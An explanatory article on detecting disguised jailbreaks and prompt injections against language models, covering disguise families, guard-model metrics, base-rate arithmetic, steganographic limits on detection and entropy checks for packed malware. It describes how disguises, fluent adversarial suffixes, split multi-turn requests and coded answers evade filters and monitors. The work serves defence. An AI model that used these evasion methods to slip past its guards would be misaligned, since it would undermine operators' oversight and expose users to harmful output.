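# Detecting disguised attacks on language models by the traces the disguise leaves

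## What is disguised, what a detector measures, and how it is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to refuse some requests, like those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. In a related attack, prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and hopes that the model follows them. Operators put filters around their models to stop both. Attackers respond by changing the form of a request until the filter no longer recognises it but the model can still interpret it. This is called input obfuscation, or disguise.

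Text disguised with swapped letters or coded words differs measurably from what people ordinarily type. A detector can look for this difference, the trace of the disguise, without working out what the request is about. When Meta released a small filter, it claimed in *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) that complex prompts that get past a model's safety training "tend to be easier rather than harder to detect". Meta gave the example of a family of role-play prompts called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", but no separate measurement to support the claim. The claim is plausible for some disguises but doubtful for others.

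### From the request to the model

Before text reaches the target model, the model an attacker wants an answer from, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and turns each token into a number. The word "bread" may well be a single token. If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin one, the word looks the same on screen, but the tokenizer probably has no single token for it and splits it into several smaller, rarer ones. A large model can often still recover the meaning because its training data included so many misspellings, codes and languages.

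Between the user and the target there is often a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Guards tend to be small because they have to run on every message. Large chat models have hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while Meta's Prompt Guard has a core of 86 million and reads at most 512 tokens at a time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters.

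Because of that difference, the target can decode a message that the guard cannot, which is one reason a disguise can work. A similar gap exists within the target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term "mismatched generalization" for inputs that are within a model's abilities but outside the range of its safety training. If a model learned to refuse from examples in plain English, it may understand a harmful request in Morse code but not refuse it.

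A guard can also check the model's answer, but this works poorly if it checks the answer alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in an earlier Anthropic system, where one classifier read prompts and another read answers. Attackers had the model reply in code words that made sense only next to the prompt. The replacement judges each stretch of the answer together with the prompt. Running a capable classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing, so a classifier that needs less screens the traffic first. In one version, it passed about a tenth of the traffic to the more capable classifier. A false alarm at the first stage takes some extra computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal.

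### Four families of disguise

A harmless question, how to bake bread, is enough to show the kinds of disguise that researchers have studied most.

Altered or invisible characters leave the question readable to a person. For example, the "a" in "bake" may come from the Cyrillic alphabet, or a character with no width may sit between two letters. Normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before it is checked, can undo many of these changes.

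Encodings and ciphers rewrite the whole message by a rule. In rot13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, "bake bread" becomes "onxr oernq". Base64, which programmers routinely use to send files as text, is another rule.

An adversarial suffix is text that an automated search finds and an attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. Early suffixes were unreadable. The bread question, for example, might be followed by a line of word fragments and stray brackets. Later searches also selected for fluency, so the same question might end with a grammatical but irrelevant sentence about the weather. NIST notes that an attacker can make this a requirement of the search, for example by requiring low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Suffixes are unusual among disguises because the request itself can stay visible.

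Rewording and fictional framing change the wording or the setting but not the spelling. For example, in a short story, a master baker explains the craft to an apprentice and gives the recipe in dialogue. NIST explains why role-play works differently from why Morse code does. With role-play, the model's tendency to follow instructions conflicts with its safety training, and the attacker sets up a case where that tendency prevails.

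Catalogues of attacks group these techniques differently. In March 2025, MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains reference lists of attack techniques, added an entry called *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*. It covers tiny text, text in the colour of the background, hidden parts of web pages, instructions inside images or file metadata, and encodings such as base64 and rot13. Several of these tricks hide text from a human reader more than from a filter. White text on a white page produces normal tokens and leaves its trace in the formatting, so a detector has to keep the formatting to find it. MITRE's full catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020), puts role-play, fiction and optimised nonsense strings under a separate entry on jailbreaks, although that entry also mentions encodings.

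Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism. They group misspellings, ciphers, paraphrase and machine-found trigger phrases under "Encoding & Obfuscation", and give role-play and fiction a separate family. They also had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model with 7 billion parameters, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations, often with several techniques each. Role-play or fictional framing was the most common disguise, appearing in 51.0% of conversations. It can leave every character and word looking normal, so a detector that looks only at spelling can miss it. Encoding and obfuscation appeared in 139 conversations and succeeded in 13, or 9.4%, the lowest rate of the seven families, compared with 6.4% for asking with no technique at all. Results from one small model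 are weak evidence about larger ones, which probably read ciphers better.

### Disguised and harmful are separate questions

Text can look disguised and be harmless, as when a developer pastes a block of base64 into a chat and asks why it won't decode. It can also be harmful without any disguise, as when someone asks for a weapon recipe in plain English. A perfect detector of odd-looking text would flag only the first message, and a perfect harm filter would flag only the second.

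The two kinds of tool are easy to mix up because both go by names like "guard" and "safety classifier". Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* labels prompts "malicious" if they explicitly try to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". Many other guardrails work from lists of harms, as Giarrusso and colleagues point out, and so give little information about how a prompt steers the model, especially when the steering takes several innocent-looking turns.

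A disguise detector measures the form of a text, and neither kind of tool measures the sender's intention. Whether odd-looking text suggests that someone is hiding something depends on who else sends text like it. Vocabulary can also mislead detectors. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reviews earlier work in which harmless prompts triggered detectors just because they contained words such as "ignore" or "system".

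### Known patterns and unusual text

Computer security has used two broad strategies for detecting intruders since the 1980s, which Axelsson compares in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Signature detection searches for predefined patterns of bad behaviour. It is quick and precise on known attacks, but it has difficulty with new ones and needs constant updating. Anomaly detection flags anything unusual as suspect. It can catch an attack that nobody has described yet, but an attacker may gradually train a self-learning system to treat the attack as normal.

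Both strategies are used on prompts. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to find "explicit, known attack patterns", and modified its tokenizer to stop broken-up words and extra spaces from preventing a match. A rule that flags any message with very high perplexity is a simple form of anomaly detection. Trained classifiers fall between the two, because they learn from known attacks and then score new ones by resemblance. Axelsson observes that a more general signature catches more variants of an attack but also more innocent behaviour.

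The baseline for anomaly detection should be a system's ordinary traffic, meaning the harmless inputs it actually receives. For example, a line of Python is normal in a coding assistant but unusual in a hotel's booking chat.

### Entropy and perplexity

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a symbol is, given a distribution over symbols:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of a symbol, and the sum runs over all the symbols that could occur. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely symbols have 3 bits, and a string that repeats one letter has none. Malware analysts use high entropy as a sign of packing, the storage of a program in compressed or encrypted form. High entropy can also be a sign of disguise in text, but if p comes from counting the letters in a message, rot13 doesn't change the entropy. Every "b" becomes an "o" and every "r" becomes an "e", so the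 same counts just move to other letters.

Perplexity can catch what letter counts miss, because it takes order and context into account. A language model gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

where N is the number of tokens and p is now the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Take four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their negative logarithms to base 2 are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 1.5 bits per token. Two to the power of 1.5 is about 2.83, and natural logarithms with exp give the same answer. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had faced 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. (The 1.5 bits average over tokens that did occur. Entropy averages over everything that could have.)

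Averaging over a whole message can hide a short stretch of improbable tokens. Suppose that 36 ordinary tokens average 1.5 bits each and four nonsense tokens at the end carry 10 bits each. The four alone have a perplexity of 1,024, but the whole message has a perplexity of about 5.1. A detector may therefore work better if it scores a message in short stretches. Perplexity also depends on the model that scores the text. A message in Welsh can have a very high perplexity under a model trained on little Welsh, even if the message disguises nothing.

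### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate, also called recall or detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves one unchanged.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in web pages, uses it together with recall and with F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

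F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

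AUROC can make a detector look better than it is at the low false positive rates an operator would care about. False positive rates under 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so a detector that caught no attacks there could still reach 0.99. In Meta's comparison on English jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The second version had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same false positive rate.

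The first version also did poorly in outside tests. *PromptShield* (2025) tested it on prompt injections and measured a true positive rate of 22.8% at a false positive rate of 2.9%. When the threshold was tightened to keep false positives within 1%, the true positive rate fell to 12.8%. Meta had reported a true positive rate of about 71% at a 1% false positive rate on its own set of injections. Akinrele and Gowda describe one way such gaps arise, in which a classifier scores attacks higher than harmless prompts on average but still scores many attacks below the strict threshold an operator needs.

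### When attacks are rare

Strict thresholds are needed because, when attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts. It finds 99 attacks but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so slightly under 1% of its alarms are real.

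On a test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, the same detector raises 99 true alarms and one false one, for an F1 of 0.99. On the million prompts, its F1 is about 0.02. If attacks made up 1 prompt in 100, half of its alarms would be real. Its true and false positive rates are the same in all three cases. Meta reported those rates and AUROC for the first Prompt Guard because they do not depend on the proportion of attacks, which differs between applications.

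People overlook the proportion so reliably that the mistake has a name, the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × TPR / (P(attack) × TPR + P(no attack) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Axelsson applied the rule to an imaginary office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of alarms are real. If detection drops to 70%, 58% of alarms are still real. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson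 concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms.

Axelsson acknowledges that the traffic figures were assumptions. He also assumed that a security officer would tolerate half of all alarms being false, though studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to him that the real limit was lower. In the few tests of real systems then available, all the anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times too often for the hypothetical office, while some signature detectors came close to the target. That evidence is old and concerns computer logs, but the arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for something rare.

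Current guards for chatbots flag only a small share of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor, or 500 exchanges per million instead of 3,800. Even so, if that million contained 100 attacks and the system caught every one, 400 of the 500 flags would be false. Screening in two stages eases the problem, and the first stage can use traces too weak to justify a refusal. In the example of a million prompts, a first check that used little compute and kept 99 of the attacks and a tenth of the harmless prompts would raise the share of attacks from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 before the more compute-intensive second check began.

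### What counts as ordinary

The false positive rate assumed in this arithmetic depends heavily on the kind of harmless input. Liu measured it on the outputs of software tools that AI agents use, such as calendars, bank accounts and shop databases. To ensure the outputs were harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no language model or attacker. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. Another, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change, and at its default setting it would have interrupted 59.8% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

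Detection varied just as much. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless inputs in a given test, then counted the injected instructions it caught. The third test, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

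The 97.5% that Meta reported for Prompt Guard 2 came from tests on jailbreaks, so it doesn't directly contradict these numbers, but neither result could have been predicted from the other. Liu attributes much of the pattern to training data. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the tests.

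Even these detection rates are somewhat optimistic. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless inputs as the test, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. The attacks were also ready-made, taken from public benchmarks. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, would lower the rates further.

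## Mathematical limits on hiding and on detecting

Liu measured the detection rates of particular detectors, and someone may build a better one. Other limits, from the theory of steganography (the practice of hiding one message inside another), hold for every possible detector. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, introduces the subject with the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners may write to each other, but a warden monitors everything they send. They hide an escape plan in innocent-looking letters, and they fail if the warden can tell that a letter hides something, even if the warden can't read the plan.

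A disguise detector has much the same job as the warden, but the theorems apply only partly to prompts because an attacker's situation differs from the prisoners'. The prisoners can agree on a secret key beforehand, while an attacker and a target model usually share no secret, so a defender who runs the same model can in principle decode whatever the target decodes. The attacker's message also has to make the target do something, whereas a prisoner's letter only has to carry information.

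### A limit on every detector

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin described the warden's problem as a choice between two probability distributions, one for ordinary messages and one for messages that hide something. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x))

P_C(x) is the probability of message x in ordinary traffic, P_S(x) is its probability among the altered messages, and the sum runs over all possible messages. The result is in bits, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Information Forensics and Security*, a survey of the field by Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), calls the measure useful because it bounds the performance of the best detector a warden can build.

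If the relative entropy is at most e bits, a detector with no false alarms misses at least a fraction 2^−e of the altered messages. Suppose half of an attacker's messages contain an invisible character that never occurs in ordinary traffic, and the other half match ordinary traffic exactly. Each ordinary message is then half as probable under the attacker's distribution as under the ordinary one, so every logarithm in the sum is log₂ 2 = 1. The relative entropy is therefore 1 bit, and the detector misses at least half of the attacks. A rule that flags the invisible character misses exactly half, so no rule without false alarms can do better.

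The proof treats a detector as sorting messages into two piles, flagged and unflagged. The relative entropy between the piles can't exceed the relative entropy between the messages. With no false alarms, all ordinary messages go into the unflagged pile. If a share β of the altered messages also goes there, the relative entropy between the piles is log₂(1/β). That is at most e, so β is at least 2^−e. Allowing a few false alarms lowers this bound only slightly. At 1 bit, a false positive rate of 1% lowers the smallest possible miss rate from 50% to about 47%.

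Swapping the two distributions in the relative entropy gives a different bound, which applies to a detector that never misses an attack. If D(P_S ‖ P_C) is e bits, such a detector flags at least a fraction 2^−e of ordinary messages. Suppose that requests for short stories make up 1/64 of a service's ordinary traffic, and that an attacker's messages look exactly like them. Each such request is 64 times as probable under the attacker's distribution, so the relative entropy is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. A detector that catches every attack must then flag every harmless request for a story, which means at least 15,625 ordinary messages per million.

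This second version suits jailbreaks better because an attacker usually imitates only one part of ordinary traffic. In the short-story example, D(P_C ‖ P_S) is infinite, since most ordinary messages have probability zero under the attacker's distribution. Cachin's bound then allows a miss rate of zero, so it doesn't constrain the detector. Each bound is an upper limit on a detector's performance and doesn't guarantee that anyone can build a detector that good.

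### Why repeated attempts help the defender

The relative entropies of independent messages add up. If each message contributes 0.5 bits, a detector with no false alarms misses at least 71% of the attacker's messages when it checks them one at a time. Ten messages contribute 5 bits, and the bound falls to 2^−5, about 3%. In the example of the invisible character, 0.5 bits corresponds to a character that appears in about 29% of the attacker's messages. The chance that all ten messages lack it is about 3%, so a defender who checks all ten would catch the attacker about 97% of the time.

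An attacker who tries one disguise after another gives the defender more evidence with each attempt. This eases the base-rate problem, because the defender can wait for several weak signs before raising an alarm. But the defender has to know which messages came from the same attacker, who may use several accounts or practise on a private copy of a similar model. Ten near-copies of one message also provide less evidence than ten independent messages.

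Combining the evidence is hard even when the defender can link the messages. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, called this pooling and listed good pooling strategies among the unsolved practical problems. More messages also don't help the defender if each one adds nothing to the score. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that added up harm scores over a conversation, against attacks that split a request into polite, harmless-looking parts. Each part scored in the ordinary range, and the running total never came near the alarm level. The monitor measured harm rather than disguise, but the same arithmetic would apply to a disguise score.

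### Leaving no trace

A disguise leaves no trace if the disguised messages follow exactly the same distribution as ordinary traffic. Ker describes two ways to achieve this in steganography. A sender who knows the distribution of ordinary messages exactly can generate new ones that match it. A sender with unlimited access to ordinary messages can instead keep drawing them until one happens to encode the secret. Ker questions whether anyone could know the distribution exactly, and points out that the second method takes a lot of work to send very little information. Hiding 10 bits this way takes about a thousand draws on average, and 20 bits about a million.

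*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a method that matches ordinary messages and requires neither knowledge of their distribution nor a shared secret, provided that those messages come from a Markov source of fixed order, in which each letter depends only on a fixed number of letters before it. Ordinary prompts don't fit this description well, since a word at the end of a long message may depend on a name at the beginning.

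An outsider can use public chat records to estimate what a company's customers write, but usually can't read the company's logs, and traffic differs between services and changes over time. The operator has a better estimate, but it too rests on a finite sample, which may include unnoticed attacks. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) make the same point about images, that neither the warden nor the hider knows the source perfectly. They conclude that perfect hiding in complex media will probably never exist.

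An imperfect match leaves some trace, but the trace may be too small to use. If each message contributes a thousandth of a bit, a thousand linked messages add up to 1 bit, and a detector with no false alarms still misses at least half of such batches. The attacker only needs a match good enough to stay under the operator's threshold, which is set high to avoid false alarms.

The theory also compares whole distributions, while an operator often has to judge a single message. If a novelist and an attacker send identical text, no detector that reads only that text can tell them apart. A detector would need other evidence, such as the account's history.

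### The square root law

An attacker who can't match ordinary traffic exactly can still hide a little. In steganography, the amount that can be hidden without detection grows with the square root of the space available. Ker gives a simple version of this square root law for an image of n independent black or white pixels, m of which carry parts of a hidden message. If m grows faster than √n, some detector can reach any desired accuracy once the image is large enough. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector does little better than guessing on large enough images.

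In an image of 10,000 pixels, each white with probability 1/2, the number of white pixels averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If a pixel carrying part of the message is white with probability 3/4, then 200 such pixels raise the expected count by 50, or one standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In an image of a million pixels, the standard deviation is 500, so 2,000 message pixels are equally hard to notice. An image 100 times as large therefore hides only ten times as much. If the sender used the same share of pixels as in the small image, or 20,000, the expected count would rise by ten standard deviations.

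Relative entropy leads to the same result. For small changes, each pixel contributes an amount proportional to the square of the share changed, (m/n)², so n pixels contribute an amount proportional to m²/n. This total stays constant if m grows in proportion to √n. In the example, the relative entropy is about 0.72 bits for the small image, 0.72 bits for the large image with 2,000 message pixels, and 72 bits for the large image with 20,000.

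The law assumes that the hiding is imperfect and that the changes are independent of one another. With perfect hiding, the capacity grows in proportion to n. The simple version also assumes that the pixels are independent, which is unrealistic, but Filler and colleagues proved the law for images in which each pixel depends on its neighbour in a chain. Ker adds that the sender and receiver need a secret key whose length is at least proportional to the message's, or the hidden part becomes too easy to locate.

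Tests on real images provide good evidence for the square root law. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested three hiding methods against four detectors and found close agreement with the law. Vlasov repeated the work with newer methods on two sets of roughly 10,000 photographs each. The law still appeared to hold, although a capacity that grows slightly faster than the square root seemed to fit the newer methods better.

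Prompts fit the assumptions less well. The closest case is a text with swapped characters scattered through it. If the attacker swaps a fixed share of the characters, longer texts are easier to detect. The law is less relevant to an adversarial suffix, which sits in one place and which a detector can score separately. Some attackers may also need only a one-line instruction planted in a long web page, and the law does not prevent them from hiding something that short.

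A warden may also alter messages, as normalisation does to prompts. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found a separate limit for this case when no secret key protects the hidden message. The number of errors needed to destroy the message grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text or image that carries it. Spreading a message more thinly therefore makes it more fragile. An attacker on a chatbot also lacks a secret key, so the result suggests that normalisation may work against scattered character changes. It probably doesn't apply to a reworded request, because removing odd characters leaves the wording intact.

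### What a single score can lose

The proof of Cachin's bound used a general rule, the data-processing inequality. If a procedure f turns every message into something else, such as a number or a yes-or-no flag, then

D(f(P_C) ‖ f(P_S)) ≤ D(P_C ‖ P_S)

where f(P_C) and f(P_S) are the distributions of the results. Entropy, perplexity and the score of a guard model are all procedures of this kind. They can lose information that separates disguised messages from ordinary ones, but they can never add any.

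Suppose that 10% of the messages to a coding assistant contain pasted code with high perplexity and the rest are plain prose. An attacker sends plain prose 90% of the time and scrambled text with the same perplexity as the code the other 10%. The attacker's messages and everyone else's then have the same distribution of perplexity scores, so any threshold flags the same share of both. But a detector might still catch the scrambled text by traces that perplexity doesn't measure, such as the lack of matching brackets and programming keywords.

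*Breaking the Assumptions* tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of attacks in fluent language, including 346 successful jailbreaks. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold. The attacks had perplexities at or below those of harmless prompts, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would have blocked most harmless traffic.

Other measurements can separate some jailbreaks from harmless prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of language models and found that the two groups became reliably separable in the early layers. The study left out attacks produced by automated search, and its jailbreaks came from prompts that people had shared online, so its result may not hold for the fluent attacks that defeated the perplexity filter. A model computes its internal activity from the text, so the activity can't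 contain distinguishing information that the text lacks, but it can make the information in the text much easier to find.

A better model of ordinary traffic doesn't necessarily make a probability-based score reliable. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) considers a detector that knows the exact probability density of ordinary data and flags points where the density is low. The density depends on how the data is represented. A reversible change of coordinates keeps all the information but lowers the density in regions it stretches and raises it in regions it squeezes. One such change makes the density equal everywhere, so the detector can no longer use it to rank points.

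Le Lan and Dinh's argument concerns continuous data, such as the vectors that a language model computes from a text. The probability of a whole text stays the same if someone relabels its characters reversibly and adjusts the distribution to match. Perplexity can still change with the tokenizer, because it is averaged over tokens and another tokenizer may split the same text into more tokens. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector needs explicit assumptions about what counts as an anomaly. A detector of disguised prompts might assume that ordinary customers rarely mix alphabets within a word or paste long strings that decode into English.

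### Three demands on a disguise

A disguise has to pass the filter, look ordinary and remain intelligible to the target model. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out similar requirements for evading classifiers of programs, images and other objects. The altered object has to keep its meaning, seem plausible to a person inspecting it and survive preprocessing such as image compression. The attacker is also limited to changes that the medium allows.

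Pierazzi and colleagues also describe how traces can arise. An attacker can change a particular feature that a classifier measures only by editing a real object, and the edit also changes other features, which they call side-effect features. In a prompt, the extra tokens from a swapped letter would be an example, since they don't help the attacker but a detector can count them.

The bread question shows that a disguise can meet some of the demands and fail others. Written in rot13, the question gets past a filter that searches for the word "bread", and a large model can read it, but it looks nothing like ordinary chat. A random scramble would pass the same filter, but the target model couldn't reliably decode it. A story about a master baker can look ordinary and stay intelligible, but whether it passes depends on whether the filter can detect the question within the story.

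*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that examines the output scores the target model, Llama 2, gives to possible tokens. An automated search for attacks usually succeeded, but it never did when it also had to keep those scores close to the ones for harmless prompts. The researchers suspect that looking ordinary to the detector conflicts with making the target comply. But a failed search is weak evidence that no such attack exists. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attacks designed with knowledge of existing detectors drove detection close to zero.

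Disguises that stay intelligible can also make a model's answers less accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how well models answered questions with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, once a jailbreak had got past their refusals. Accuracy fell by up to 91%. The drop wasn't consistently larger or smaller for attacks that succeeded more often, and it wasn't smaller for more capable models. The largest drop came from a method that rewrites requests in ordinary language, so the difficulty of decoding a cipher can't fully explain the losses. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to attackers who target the strongest models, so it is doubtful that the loss of accuracy is a general rule.

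The three demands need not conflict mathematically. They depend on the filter's decision rule, the mix of ordinary traffic and the target's abilities. An attacker needs only one message that satisfies all three. A more capable target can read more kinds of disguise, so the attacker has more to choose from, but a more capable filter also recognises more of them.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

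Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. They assume that the filter can't see inside the model and that time-lock puzzles (problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computing to solve) exist. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved that even a strong filter can't judge answers by their meaning if the model can encode them with any reversible code that the user knows how to undo and the filter doesn't.

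Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, so the theorem doesn't show that filters must fail on the models people actually use. The proof also assumes the attacker has a program that generates the innocent prompts, and so knows exactly what ordinary traffic looks like, which an outsider normally doesn't. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that does as much computing as the target or reads its internal activity. Glukhov and colleagues say that their theorem about answers does not extend to prompts, but they point out that judging what a program in a prompt would do is undecidable in general, meaning no procedure gives the right verdict for every program. Strictly, this applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they note that the task is hard on real ones too.

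Checking the answer remains useful in many cases. Ball and colleagues call it trivial to build a filter for answers whose harm is easy to judge, so a disguised request may reach the model and still fail if the model replies in plain English. They prove that filtering can be intractable when harm is hard to judge, and give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. An attacker can also ask the model to encode its answer. An operator could block every answer the filter can't read, but that would stop some harmless uses, such as encrypting or compressing a file. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring alongside the filters.

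## Packed programs: entropy as a sign of concealment

Antivirus companies dealt with disguised programs long before chatbots existed. A common disguise is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. A scanner that searches a packed file for known malicious code won't find it, because the code isn't readable until the program starts. But the compressed or encrypted bytes look unusual, and a scanner can detect them with little computation by measuring entropy.

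### Why packed bytes have high entropy

A file is a sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 values, so its entropy can't exceed 8 bits per byte. Ordinary files stay below that because some byte values are much more common than others. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues give an average of 4.7 bits per byte for English text, and measured about 6.2 for the code of 1,000 Windows programs (*Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem*, 2020).

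Compression removes this unevenness. Suppose that a file uses four symbols, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per symbol, but a code that gives every symbol the same length needs 2. A compressor can give the most common symbol the code 0, the next one 10, and the two rare ones 110 and 111. The average length falls to 1.75 bits, and zeros and ones become equally common in the output. If the symbols are independent, nobody can guess the next bit better than chance. Encryption has a similar effect, because the output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key.

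Many harmless files have high entropy for the same reason. *ViPER* (2026), a paper on malware detection, lists compressed archives, installers and media files among the causes of false alarms.

A packed program must also contain its own unpacking routine, which gives a detector a second trace to look for. A disguised prompt may contain no such routine, because the target model can already decode base64 or rot13.

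### The thresholds of 2007

Mantovani and colleagues credit Robert Lyda and James Hamrock with first using entropy to classify packed malware. Lyda and Hamrock's tool, Bintropy, splits a file into 256-byte blocks and calculates each block's entropy from the counts of its byte values. It skips blocks that are mostly zeros, because compilers fill gaps with zeros and such blocks would lower the average entropy.

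To set their thresholds, Lyda and Hamrock took 100 programs from the Windows XP system folder. They measured the entropy of the programs unmodified, after packing with three different packers, and after encryption. They also measured some plain text files for comparison.

| Files | Average entropy | Highest block, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.347 | 4.715 |
| Native programs | 5.099 | 6.227 |
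| Packed programs | 6.801 | 7.233 |
| Encrypted programs | 7.175 | 7.303 |

The encrypted programs score well below 8 bits because the blocks are so short. A 256-byte block reaches 8 bits only if every byte value occurs exactly once. In a block of random bytes, some values repeat and others never appear, so the expected entropy is about 7.175 bits. Lyda and Hamrock measured the same average for the encrypted programs, which by this measure looked like random data. Because the score depends on block length, a threshold for 256-byte blocks doesn't carry over to whole files, where random data can score almost 8 bits.

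Bintropy labels a file as packed if its average entropy is above 6.677 and its highest block entropy is above 7.199. Lyda and Hamrock expected this rule to flag 0.038% of unpacked programs and to miss 0.005% of packed ones.

The second figure doesn't follow from their data, because both thresholds are the lower ends of 99.99% confidence intervals for the packed group's average. Such an interval shows how precisely the sample estimates that average, not how far individual files lie from it, and it narrows as the sample grows. A confidence interval for the average height of a city's adults may be only a centimetre wide, and nearly half of the adults will still be shorter than its lower end.

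The interval, 6.677 to 6.926, implies a standard deviation among individual files of about 0.32 bits for 100 files, or about 0.55 if the three packed copies of each program count separately. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rule misses the 35% to 41% of packed programs that score below 6.677. This estimate is rough, but it is several thousand times the miss rate that Lyda and Hamrock expected.

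Their false positive rate is more believable for the files they measured, because the native programs averaged nearly four standard deviations below the threshold of 6.677. But those programs all came from one folder of one operating system, a narrow sample of ordinary software.

### Packed files that keep their entropy low

Lyda and Hamrock warned that malware authors could lower a packed file's entropy by adding redundant bytes. To measure how often malware authors did something like this, Mantovani and colleagues downloaded 50,000 malicious Windows programs submitted between 2013 and 2019 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. They included a program only if more than 20 engines flagged it as malicious and the whole file and each of its sections had entropy below 7.0 bits, a threshold many tools use. An entropy check at 7.0 would therefore have classified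 all 50,000 as unpacked.

They then ran each program in a virtual machine and checked whether it wrote bytes to memory and later executed them, which is the defining behaviour of packing. They discarded 3,705 programs that did too little to judge. Of the remaining 46,295 programs, 14,583 (31.5%) were packed. A further 11.6% hid high-entropy data in places that the entropy checks had skipped, such as the gap between a file's header and its first section. In a separate set of 476 low-entropy programs from targeted hacking campaigns, 15% were packed.

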